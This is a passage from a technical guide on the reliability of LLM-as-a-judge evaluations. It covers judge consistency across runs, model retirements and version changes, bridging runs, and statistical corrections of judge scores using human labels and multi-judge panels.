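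Ayyagari measured how far they cancel out on whole benchmarks. Four judges graded saved answers from ten candidates ten times at temperature 0. In Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. In MT-Bench it gives each answer a mark, so a change there means that two runs disagreed about which of two candidates, if either, answered a question better. The table shows how often two runs of the same judge disagreed:

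| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |

These percentages are not comparable with Yagubyan's, because Yagubyan measures the share of runs in the minority and Ayyagari measures the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If a judge's verdicts split seven to three over ten runs, Yagubyan's measure is 30% and Ayyagari's is 47% (21 of the 45 possible pairs).

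Most verdicts were the same in every run. Gemini gave more than one verdict on only 12.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons, but on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. These figures may understate how often verdicts change, because Ayyagari did not stop the provider from reusing stored replies. If the provider reused replies more often for Haiku, that would explain part of Haiku's lead in consistency.

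The rankings changed less between runs than the verdicts did. Each judge put the same candidate first in all ten runs, and no candidate went from beating the baseline to losing to it. Candidates with close scores did change places. With Gemini as judge, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had AlpacaEval win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, and their order reversed in four of the ten runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the pairs of runs.

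More runs can't make up for too few questions. When Ayyagari repeatedly resampled the 500 Arena-Hard questions, Gemini's results did not separate six of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking, and six would have remained unresolved even without any variation between runs. New questions may therefore be a better use of money than a sixth run when the claim is that one system is slightly better than another.

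Ayyagari recommends at least five runs and asks researchers to publish the scores from each. Five runs cost five times as much as one, so a project with little money could repeat only a sample. Han and Kim did this with 500 contests, and the share of verdicts that were identical across three runs ranged from 81% to 100%. Each repeat has to call the model again, because a stored reply will always match the first one. The random code that Inspect adds to the prompt prevents its own cache from returning old replies, but changing the prompt may itself alter some verdicts.

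### Finding the verdicts to distrust

A judge that always picks the longer answer will repeat itself perfectly and still be wrong, so consistency alone can't show which verdicts to trust. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, try to identify unreliable verdicts without human labels. They use a panel of several judges and combine three warning signs for each item:

- **Uncertainty:** the panel as a whole has no clear preference.
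- **Mismatch:** a judge is unsure, or confident of something the other judges' verdicts don't predict.
- **Sensitivity:** preferences shift when the answers swap places or the rubric changes.

Each sign becomes a percentile $z$ between 0 and 1, where 0.9 means that the item looks riskier than 90% of a reference set. The risk score is

$$\text{risk} = 1 - \sqrt[3]{(1-z_U)(1-z_C)(1-z_S)}$$

where $U$, $C$ and $S$ stand for the three signs in the order above. With percentiles of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the risk is 0.71, while their plain average is 0.63. One strong warning therefore counts for more than it would in an average.

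On Chatbot Arena contests, the majority of 17 judges was wrong 34% of the time overall and 20% of the time on the lowest-risk half of the items. On multiple-choice exam questions, the error rate fell from 23% to 6%. Simpler methods achieve much of this gain. An older statistical model for combining annotators' labels had an error rate of 22% on the Arena contests and 9% on the exam questions.

The score is useful for deciding which verdicts a person should check first, but calculating it requires the probabilities behind each verdict, which not every provider supplies. If all the judges confidently make the same mistake however the researcher words the prompt, none of the three signs will reveal it.

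### When the model behind a name changes

Providers can change which model some names refer to. OpenAI's `chat-latest` refers to the latest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it on 7 October 2026, so an evaluation that used this name for its judge in September and again in November would have used two different models. A dated name such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` fixes the version. "GPT-4o" alone could also mean `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`. Even with a dated name, the provider can change its hardware or server software without telling users.

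Ayyagari found that changing the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average mark for the same MT-Bench answers from 8.33 to 7.64. On Arena-Hard, the rank correlation (tau) between the two versions was 0.78, which means they ordered about five of the 45 pairs of candidates differently. Between runs of the same version, tau averaged 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.92 for Sonnet 4.6, so changing the version altered the ranking more than rerunning the judge usually did. However, a length limit had cut off some of the Arena-Hard answers, which may have affected the comparison.

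Open-weight models have a related problem, because several companies can host the same model under the same name. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites Yuan and colleagues, who found that the type and number of processors, the batch size and the numerical precision all changed models' answers and accuracy at temperature 0. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites shifts of up to 16.6 points in benchmark scores when only the serving software changed. In its own tests, replies could also depend on whether the server reused stored calculations for the beginning of a prompt, and compressing the model made this worse. Grading prompts often begin with the same long instructions, so hosts have good reason to reuse those calculations.

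### Retired judges

Providers eventually switch models off. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, while preview models may get only two weeks. But on 14 October 2026, it gave only three months' notice that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and warns that dates can differ between cloud platforms.

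These dates affect several default judges. Opik's default, gpt-5-nano, shuts down on 11 December 2026. GPT-4o mini, the default judge in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, and GPT-4o, DeepEval's earlier default, follow in January. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all three, but this is general advice for developers and doesn't cover grading. Luna was the judge whose ranking barely resembled the human one in Han and Kim's study, so it needs testing before it replaces them.

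Benchmarks also depend on models that their providers no longer offer. A 2025 version of the leaderboard for EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, names Claude Sonnet 3.7 as its judge, and *Anthropic models*, an independent directory, lists that model as retired. Anyone adding a new candidate to those results needs a different judge. OpenAI shut down the baseline models for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard on 26 March 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. Researchers can still compare candidates with the saved baseline answers, but they can't get answers from those models to new questions.

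Grading services can disappear too. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its Evals service, including the graders that ran on its own servers, and told users to move to another tool, Promptfoo. Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires models, researchers lose access to ones they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights of its models and hopes to make past models available again, but has not set a date.

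### The bridging run

Before comparing results across a change of judge, a researcher can do a bridging run, in which the old and new judges grade the same stored answers. The run needs answers from every candidate in the comparison. The prompt, parser and framework version should stay the same so that any difference in grades comes from the judge.

Suppose both judges grade 400 answers. The old judge alone passes 30 of them, the new judge alone passes 10, and they agree on the rest. If $b$ is the first number, $c$ the second and $n$ the total, the change in score and its standard error are

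$$d = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad SE = \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

The new judge scores the answers 5 points lower, with a standard error of 1.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 8 points lower. If the judges had graded two separate sets of 400 answers and scored them 70% and 65%, the margin of error would have been twice as wide. Most of the uncertainty would then have come from differences between the answers.

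Adding those 5 points to every later score works only if the new judge is equally strict with every candidate. Adding a constant doesn't change a ranking, so it couldn't have reconciled the two Claude Sonnet versions, which ordered some candidates differently. The researcher should therefore calculate the change separately for each candidate. If the changes differ by more than chance would explain, it is safer to regrade all the old answers with the new judge and drop the old scores from the comparison.

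Running the old judge twice shows how much of the difference is ordinary variation and whether the old judge still reproduces its published scores. If it doesn't, something else has changed, such as the framework or the model served under the same name.

The best time for a bridging run is before the old judge's shutdown date. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older version, but the platform withdrew the older one during the study. After the shutdown, a bridging run is still possible if someone saved the candidates' answers and the old judge's verdict on each one, not just an average score in a paper, because then only the new judge has to run.

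A bridging run measures how the two judges differ but can't show which is more accurate.

### Open-weight or hosted judges

A team can keep using an open-weight judge after its developer retires it. The team can store the model's files and the serving software, turn on batch-invariant calculation, and run the same judge years later. Thinking Machines Lab notes that results can still change with a different processor or software version. A team that runs the model on someone else's server loses much of this control.

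Hosted models are often stronger and don't require a team to own or rent expensive hardware, but the difference in quality depends on the task. The open-weight gpt-oss 120b made fewer errors than Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash on Vaugrante and Hagendorff's exam answers, while the open-weight Qwen3-32B was far behind the best judge on LLMBar's misleading pairs.

An archived judge is worth a small loss of accuracy if a benchmark should last several years, but accuracy matters more for a single comparison between two current systems. A team can also use a hosted judge for its main results and have an archived open-weight judge grade the same answers. When the hosted judge is no longer available, the archived one can still grade both old and new candidates.

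### The minimum record

Another team can rebuild an evaluation only if the report, or the files published with it, identifies every part that can change a verdict:

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | The full dated name; for open weights, the exact release, a checksum of the files and the numerical precision |
| Host | The provider and address; for a self-hosted model, the serving software, its version and the hardware |
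| Settings | Temperature, seed, reasoning effort and length limit, including defaults and any setting the framework dropped |
| Prompt | The complete template with its rubric and examples, and the order of the answers |
| Parser and failure rule | The code, the number of unreadable replies, the retry rule and how missing verdicts count |
| Raw replies | Every reply from the judge, with the item and the candidate's answer |
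| Runs | The framework version, the dates and the number of repeats |

Han and Kim's preregistered study is a good model, since they also released every verdict and the analysis code.

Raw replies are the most important thing for researchers to keep. Yang and colleagues couldn't check their debate results for parsing failures because they had saved only the verdicts. With the raw replies, another team can test a different parser or recount the failures even after the judge is no longer available.

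## Correcting a judge's scores with human labels

If people grade some of the answers from a bridging run, a researcher can estimate how often each judge wrongly passes or fails an answer and use those error rates to correct both judges' scores. This puts both sets of scores on the human graders' scale.

A researcher who changes judges can reuse the human labels, because they apply to the answers. The new judge only has to grade the labelled answers. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, ran three judges on the same 200 answers, which one annotator had labelled. Its main judge, GPT-5-mini, wrongly failed six of them and wrongly passed one.

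### The correction for a pass rate

Let $\theta$ be a candidate's true pass rate, meaning the share of its answers that people would pass. A judge with sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$ passes a share $Se$ of the good answers and a share $1-Sp$ of the bad ones, so the pass rate it reports is

$$p = \theta\,Se + (1-\theta)(1-Sp) = \theta\,(Se+Sp-1) + (1-Sp)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

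$$\theta = \frac{p+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose a candidate gives 300 answers, of which 200 are good. Judge 1 is lenient and judge 2 is strict:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Good answers passed | 190 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
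| Bad answers passed | 20 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Reported pass rate | 70% | 55% |
| Corrected pass rate | (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 66.7% | (0.55 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 66.7% |

The corrected scores match the true rate of two thirds. The correction changes only the average, so the judges still disagree on at least 45 of the 300 answers. The correction also works for win rates without ties, if "good" means that people preferred the candidate's answer.

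The denominator, $Se+Sp-1$, measures how well a judge separates good answers from bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often, in which case no formula can correct the scores. The judge also multiplies the true difference between candidates by this factor. Both judges here have a denominator of 0.75, so a true lead of 8 points appears as 6.

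An imperfect judge can overrate some candidates and underrate others. Judge 1 overrates candidates whose true pass rate is below 80% and underrates those above it, because strong candidates have few bad answers for it to pass by mistake. This is one reason adding a constant to the old scores after changing judges can fail, even if neither judge favours particular candidates.

The correction matters most when a judge looks for something rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. Its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%, so it wrongly matched 3.2% of the pairs that differed. When it matched about 20% of pairs, the correction changed the result by less than a percentage point. But the correction lowers a reported rate of 5% to about 2%, because most of the reported matches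 are false. The paper's conclusions stayed the same, but a safety evaluation that counts rare harmful answers could overstate their rate by a similar factor.

### The uncertainty from estimating error rates

The example treats sensitivity and specificity as known, but a researcher has to estimate them from a limited number of labelled answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this in the margin of error. Before small adjustments for sample size, their standard error is

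$$SE = \frac{1}{Se+Sp-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}+\frac{\theta^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers that only the judge grades, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of labelled answers that people failed and passed.

Suppose judge 1 grades 1,000 new answers and people label 200 others, of which 67 are bad and 133 good. The corrected score is 66.7%, with a margin of error of 6.6 points. The uncorrected score has a margin of only 2.8 points, but its interval, from 67.2% to 72.8%, excludes the true rate. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers, the corrected score's margin would still be 5.4 points, because the judge's error rates are estimated from only 200 labels.

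Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The usual 95% intervals around its raw scores almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

They also give an example in which about 200 labels make the interval less than ten points wide. This is a favourable case because the same judge passes 30% of the answers, the same share it would pass if every answer were bad. The corrected pass rate is therefore zero, and the interval is cut off there because a pass rate can't be negative. If half of the answers were good, their formula would give an interval about 18 points wide with the same number of labels.

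A researcher can narrow the interval a little by choosing how many good and bad answers to label. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each, then adding more of the kind that contributes most to the uncertainty. For judge 1, their rule gives about 92 bad answers and 108 good ones, which reduces the margin from 6.6 points to 6.4. Choosing answers by the judge's verdict would distort the error rates that the labels are meant to measure. Taking extra bad answers from a weaker candidate is also risky, because the judge's error rates may be different for that candidate.

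The formula can return impossible results when there are very few labels of one kind. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether the items that language models recommended were in a given catalogue. Only three of the labelled items for MovieLens, a film catalogue, were outside the catalogue, so the estimate of specificity depended on those three. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero, and the paper kept the raw rates as its main results.

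#### Using the human labels alone

Anyone with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of those answers that people passed. If the labelled answers are a random sample of the candidate's answers, the margin of error is 6.5 points. Adding judge 1's scores on 1,000 more answers gives a margin of 6.6 points, so the judge doesn't improve the estimate in this example.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected score beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the judge can grade unlimited answers, both must be at least about 85%, or higher if the candidate's pass rate is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, which they consider an easier task.

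### Prediction-powered inference

The sensitivity–specificity correction uses human labels only to measure the judge's error rates. But people passed about two thirds of the labelled answers, and that is also evidence about the candidate. Prediction-powered inference uses both the error rates and this direct evidence. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for any study that combines a few real measurements with many machine predictions.

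For a judge, the method takes its average score on the new answers and subtracts its average error on the labelled ones:

$$\hat\theta = \bar J_{\text{new}} - (\bar J_{\text{lab}} - \bar H_{\text{lab}})$$

Here $\bar J$ is the share of answers that the judge passed and $\bar H$ is the share that people passed. Suppose the judge passes 70% of 1,000 new answers. On the 200 labelled answers, the judge passes 141 and people pass 134, so its pass rate is 3.5 points too high. Subtracting this from 70% gives a corrected score of 66.5%. This method doesn't require calculating sensitivity or specificity.

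A poor judge makes the result less precise without biasing it, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains. But the result can then be less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight, $\lambda$, that depends on how informative the judge is:

$$\hat\theta = \bar H_{\text{lab}} + \lambda\,(\bar J_{\text{new}} - \bar J_{\text{lab}})$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate does not use the judge's scores, and with $\lambda = 1$, it is the same as in the original method. The best value for judge 1 in the running example is about 0.66.

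Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the sensitivity–specificity correction. Their formulas give these margins of error for judge 1, with 200 randomly chosen labelled answers and 1,000 others:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.5 points |
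| Sensitivity–specificity correction | 6.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 4.6 points |

To get a margin of 4.6 points without a judge, people would have to label about 400 answers.

This precision depends on labelling a representative sample of the candidate's answers. Suppose a researcher instead reuses an older labelled set in which only half of the answers are good. Judge 1 passes 57.5% of that set, so it overestimates the share of good answers by 7.5 points. It overestimates the new candidate's share by only 3.3 points, so subtracting 7.5 gives 62.5% instead of 66.7%. The sensitivity–specificity correction still gives 66.7%, because the judge passes the same share of good answers and the same share of bad answers in both sets. Lee and colleagues prefer this correction for that reason.

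The labelled answers should also be ones that weren't used to develop the grading prompt. If a researcher revised the prompt until the judge graded those answers accurately, the judge's errors will be smaller on them than on other answers, and the correction will be too small. Both methods also treat the human labels as correct, so any mistake the annotators share will carry over into every judge's corrected scores.

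### A judge that is more lenient towards one candidate

Error rates measured on one candidate's answers can be used to correct every candidate's scores only if the judge has the same error rates on all of them. A bias toward one candidate's style, answer length or model family is enough to break this assumption.

Suppose candidates A and B each give 200 good answers and 100 bad ones. Judge 1 passes 95% of the good answers from both. It passes 20% of A's bad answers but 40% of B's, perhaps because B writes more confidently. The researcher has labelled only A's answers:

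| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Reported by judge 1 | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 66.7% | 75.6% |
| Corrected with each candidate's own error rates | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The candidates are equally good, but B leads by 6.7 points before the correction and 8.9 points after it. The formula divides by 0.75 to restore real differences that the judge has shrunk. Here the difference comes entirely from the judge's errors, so the division makes the result less accurate.

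Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this error. If the researcher corrects B's score with A's error rates, the result is off by

$$\frac{\theta_B\,(Se_B-Se_A) - (1-\theta_B)(Sp_B-Sp_A)}{Se_A+Sp_A-1}$$

which for this example is $(0.333 \times 0.2)/0.75$, or 8.9 points. The weaker the judge, the smaller the denominator and the larger the error.

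#### A reversed comparison

Fiedler tested borrowed error rates on multiple-choice exam questions with known answers. Mistral Large judged responses from two candidates, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It read each candidate's reasoning without the final choice and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. On biology questions, it passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. It also passed more than 60% of each candidate's wrong answers.

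| Biology questions | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Raw score from the judge | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 points |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, labels for both | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 points |

(The estimates are medians from repeated resampling, so the leads don't always equal the differences between the scores.)

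Applying Qwen's error rates to Gemma 3 made an already wrong result much worse. The corrected scores put Gemma 3 behind Qwen by 33.0 points, when it was actually ahead, and the 95% interval for the difference, from −49.3 to −19.4, didn't reveal the error. Labelling half as many answers from each candidate used the same total number of labels and got the direction right, although it exaggerated Gemma 3's lead. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, borrowing Qwen's error rates put Gemma 3 behind by 21.8 points. That judge was also stricter with Gemma 3 than with Qwen, despite belonging to the same family as Gemma 3.

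This is an extreme case, because Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Part of the difference may also come from the test itself. The judge was instructed to pass only accurate and sufficient reasoning, but the reference was based only on the final choice, so rejecting a correct choice for thin reasoning would count as a wrongful fail.

On maths questions, the judges graded better and the two candidates were almost equal, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead. Correcting the scores with borrowed error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Weighted prediction-powered inference, using labels for both candidates, put Gemma 0.9 and 0.8 points behind, with intervals that included the true difference.

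#### The cost of labelling every candidate

A researcher who wants to share error rates between candidates has to check that the rates are similar, which requires labels for each candidate anyway. Fiedler recommends comparing $Se+Sp-1$ across candidates and not sharing labels if the difference is clearly above or below zero. This check was too weak in the maths results, where both intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction gave the wrong answer. With a labelled set of ordinary size, the check can miss a difference in strictness large enough to decide a close comparison.

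It is therefore safer to label a random sample of each candidate's answers and correct each score with its own labels. At 200 labels per candidate, ten candidates need 2,000. Smaller samples leave wide intervals. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 labels for each side of a comparison, and the interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points. When a project can't get more labels, it may be better to label answers from only the two or three candidates that matter for the decision.

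The error rates can also change with the type of question. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* misjudged 2.3% of film recommendations and 21.8% of Amazon product recommendations. Human labels from one part of a benchmark may therefore give poor estimates of the judge's error rates on the rest.

### Why a judge may save at most half of the labels

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge's agreement with human labels is at least 50% but no higher than the candidate's true pass rate, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In that case, 200 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give at most the precision of 400 human labels alone, however many extra answers the judge grades.

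Suppose a candidate gives bad answers 10% of the time, and the judge also misgrades 10% of answers. People need enough labels to estimate the candidate's failure rate if they don't use the judge, or the judge's error rate if they do. Both rates are 10%, so either estimate takes a similar number of labels.

The judge's verdicts still contain some information about which answers are bad, so a good correction saves something. How much depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. At best, the judge multiplies the value of the labels by

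$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

If half of the judge's mistakes in the example are wrongful passes and half are wrongful fails, $\rho^2$ is about 0.20, and 100 labels are worth about 125. If all its mistakes are wrongful fails, the judge fails all 10 bad answers and 10 good ones, and 100 labels are worth 180. Even then, a failed answer is as likely to be good as bad, so people still have to check which it is. Dorner and colleagues prove that $\rho^2$ can't exceed 0.5 under their condition, which gives the factor of two.

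High agreement between a judge and human labels doesn't guarantee that the judge will reduce the number of labels needed. If a candidate is right 95% of the time and a judge passes 95% of its answers at random, the judge will agree with the human labels on 90.5% of answers. The judge's average score is correct, but its verdicts are unrelated to which answers are right, so using it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

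In tests on exam questions and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that in nearly every case, using a judge could reduce the number of human labels needed by less than a factor of two, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the candidate. The exception was Llama 2 7B, a much weaker candidate than its judges. The tests used models from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem concerns the gap between judge and candidate, so newer models don't remove the limit. It is still likely to apply when a team tests a model stronger than any available judge.

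The limit doesn't apply if judging is much easier than answering, for example because the judge has a reference answer. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the candidate, the maximum rises from 2 to 20. The theorem also assumes that people label a random sample. Labelling more of the answers on which the judge is unreliable can help, but even then the judge rarely saved more than half of the labels in the paper's experiments.

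### Estimating reliability without human labels

Some methods try to avoid human labels by comparing judges with each other. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a reliability number for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that judge $k$ prefers system $i$ to system $j$ becomes

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-r_k(u_i-u_j)}}$$

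where $u$ is a system's score, the logarithm of its Bradley–Terry strength, and $r_k$ is the judge's reliability. If two systems' scores differ by 1, a judge with a reliability of 2 prefers the better system 88% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.05 prefers it 51% of the time, which is almost a coin toss. Software searches for the scores and reliabilities that best explain all the verdicts together. Unlike a majority vote, the resulting ranking depends mostly on the judges that separate the systems clearly.

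In one test with eight judges, estimated reliabilities ranged from 0.05 for a Llama 70B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 3.5 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo. On 20 older Chatbot Arena systems graded by ten judges, weighting the judges by reliability gave a rank correlation of 0.996 with the human ranking, compared with 0.970 when all judges counted equally. Weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but its lead over Claude-v1 was only 0.003 points, far less than the margin of error. The systems varied widely in ability, from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, so the test provides little evidence about rankings of close competitors.

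Xu, Tan and colleagues caution that a judge's "reliability", $r_k$, measures how sharply it separates systems along the fitted ranking, not whether its verdicts are correct. Suppose four of five judges give longer answers higher scores, and the fifth judge's scores don't depend on length. The fitted ranking will favour systems that write long answers, and the fifth judge's verdicts will fit it worst, so the model will give the least weight to the only judge without the bias.

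An error that all the judges share can't be detected from their verdicts alone. If every judge favors the same formatting, for example, the verdicts are consistent with each other, and more comparisons only narrow the interval around the wrong ranking. The model assumes that judges' errors are independent after accounting for the systems' scores and the judges' reliabilities, and the paper leaves shared biases to future work.

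Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* They consider rankings of single answers, each with a fixed feature such as being long. Let $u$ be an answer's quality, let $x$ be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and let $c$ be the judge's preference for length. The comparisons reveal only the total, $u + cx$. If long answers are 1 point better and the judge is neutral, the verdicts have the same probabilities as if all answers were equally good and the judge gave long ones a 1-point bonus. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help separate the two explanations.

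By the same algebra, comparing several judges can show that one favors long answers more than another does, but not which judge is neutral. Software that reports a "debiased" ranking therefore has to make an assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated. When Xu, Zeng and colleagues built answers for which this was true, correcting the scores of several cheap, biased judges greatly improved the selection of the best five answers. The correction made results worse on SummEval and Nectar, two public datasets where the assumption didn't hold.

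Separating answer quality from a judge's bias requires information beyond the judge's verdicts. One source is a short and a long version of an answer with the same content, because any preference between them must come from length. The other is a small set of trusted labels. With ten or more labels, a test of whether the correction improved agreement with them never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 simulated decisions.

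## Combining the verdicts of several judges

To keep a result from depending on one judge, a researcher can have several judges grade every answer and combine their verdicts. The argument for this goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority is right more often than a single voter.

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of items (0.8³) and exactly two are right on another 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right on 89.6%. With five such judges, the majority is right on 94.2%. But if the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right on only 80%, however many judges there are.

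### Panels of small models

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing GPT-4, the usual judge in 2024, with a panel of three smaller models from different companies: GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Cohere's Command R. The panel decided pass-or-fail verdicts by majority. For scores from 1 to 5 it used the average, because three judges often gave no clear majority. On three sets of factual questions, the panel agreed with human graders more than GPT-4 did (the figures are Cohen's kappa):

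| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best single member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel also cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4. Most of the panel's lead over GPT-4 came from having better judges for this task rather than from the vote, since its best member alone did almost as well overall and slightly better on HotpotQA. Some of the lead also came from GPT-4's prompt, since telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

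The vote did more to make scoring fair between candidates. On harder questions, Verga and colleagues compared the score each judge gave a candidate with the score human graders gave it. The standard deviation of the gap across candidates was 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the highest of any judge. The panel members overrated different candidates, so voting cancelled some of their errors.

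### What correlated errors do to a vote

In their study of judge upgrades, Yang and colleagues measured how far real votes are from being independent. They had Qwen3 and MiniMax judges grade the same pairs several times at a temperature of 0.7 and calculated the correlation between the errors, $\rho$, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones.

They then corrected the prediction for this correlation. The simple calculation assumes that a judge has the same chance of being right on every item. In the corrected version, that chance, $q$, varies between items, so a judge can be nearly always right on some and nearly always wrong on others. If $p$ is the judge's overall accuracy, the predicted accuracy of three votes is the average

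$$\mathbb{E}\left[3q^2-2q^3\right], \qquad q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

The beta distribution describes how $q$ is spread between 0 and 1. As $\rho$ approaches 1, almost all items end up near one extreme or the other, where asking again changes nothing. For judges that are right 80% of the time, the formula and its equivalent for five votes give:

| Error correlation | Three votes | Five votes |
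|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 0.4 | 82.5% | 83.3% |
| 0.7 | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| 0.95 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

On LLMBar's misleading pairs, the correlation between a judge's votes was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges. Predictions that assumed independent votes were typically wrong by 7.8 points, while predictions corrected for the correlation were typically wrong by 0.8. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a total gain of about eight pairs out of 419. It was a poor candidate for voting because it was right less than half the time, and five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%.

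Using different models should help more than asking one model repeatedly, but Yang and colleagues found that mixed juries also did worse than they would have if the judges' errors were independent.

### Nine judges worth two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a mixed panel more thoroughly, with nine models from seven families. In two tasks, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the better explanation of a short story. The reference label was the majority choice of 100 people. Another test used pairs of answers from RewardBench.

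| Dataset | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

If the judges had erred independently, the panel would have been right on about 94% of the MNLI items. Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of votes. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, it is

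$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6. Similarly, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that a panel of 32 judges was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes on the same three language tasks.

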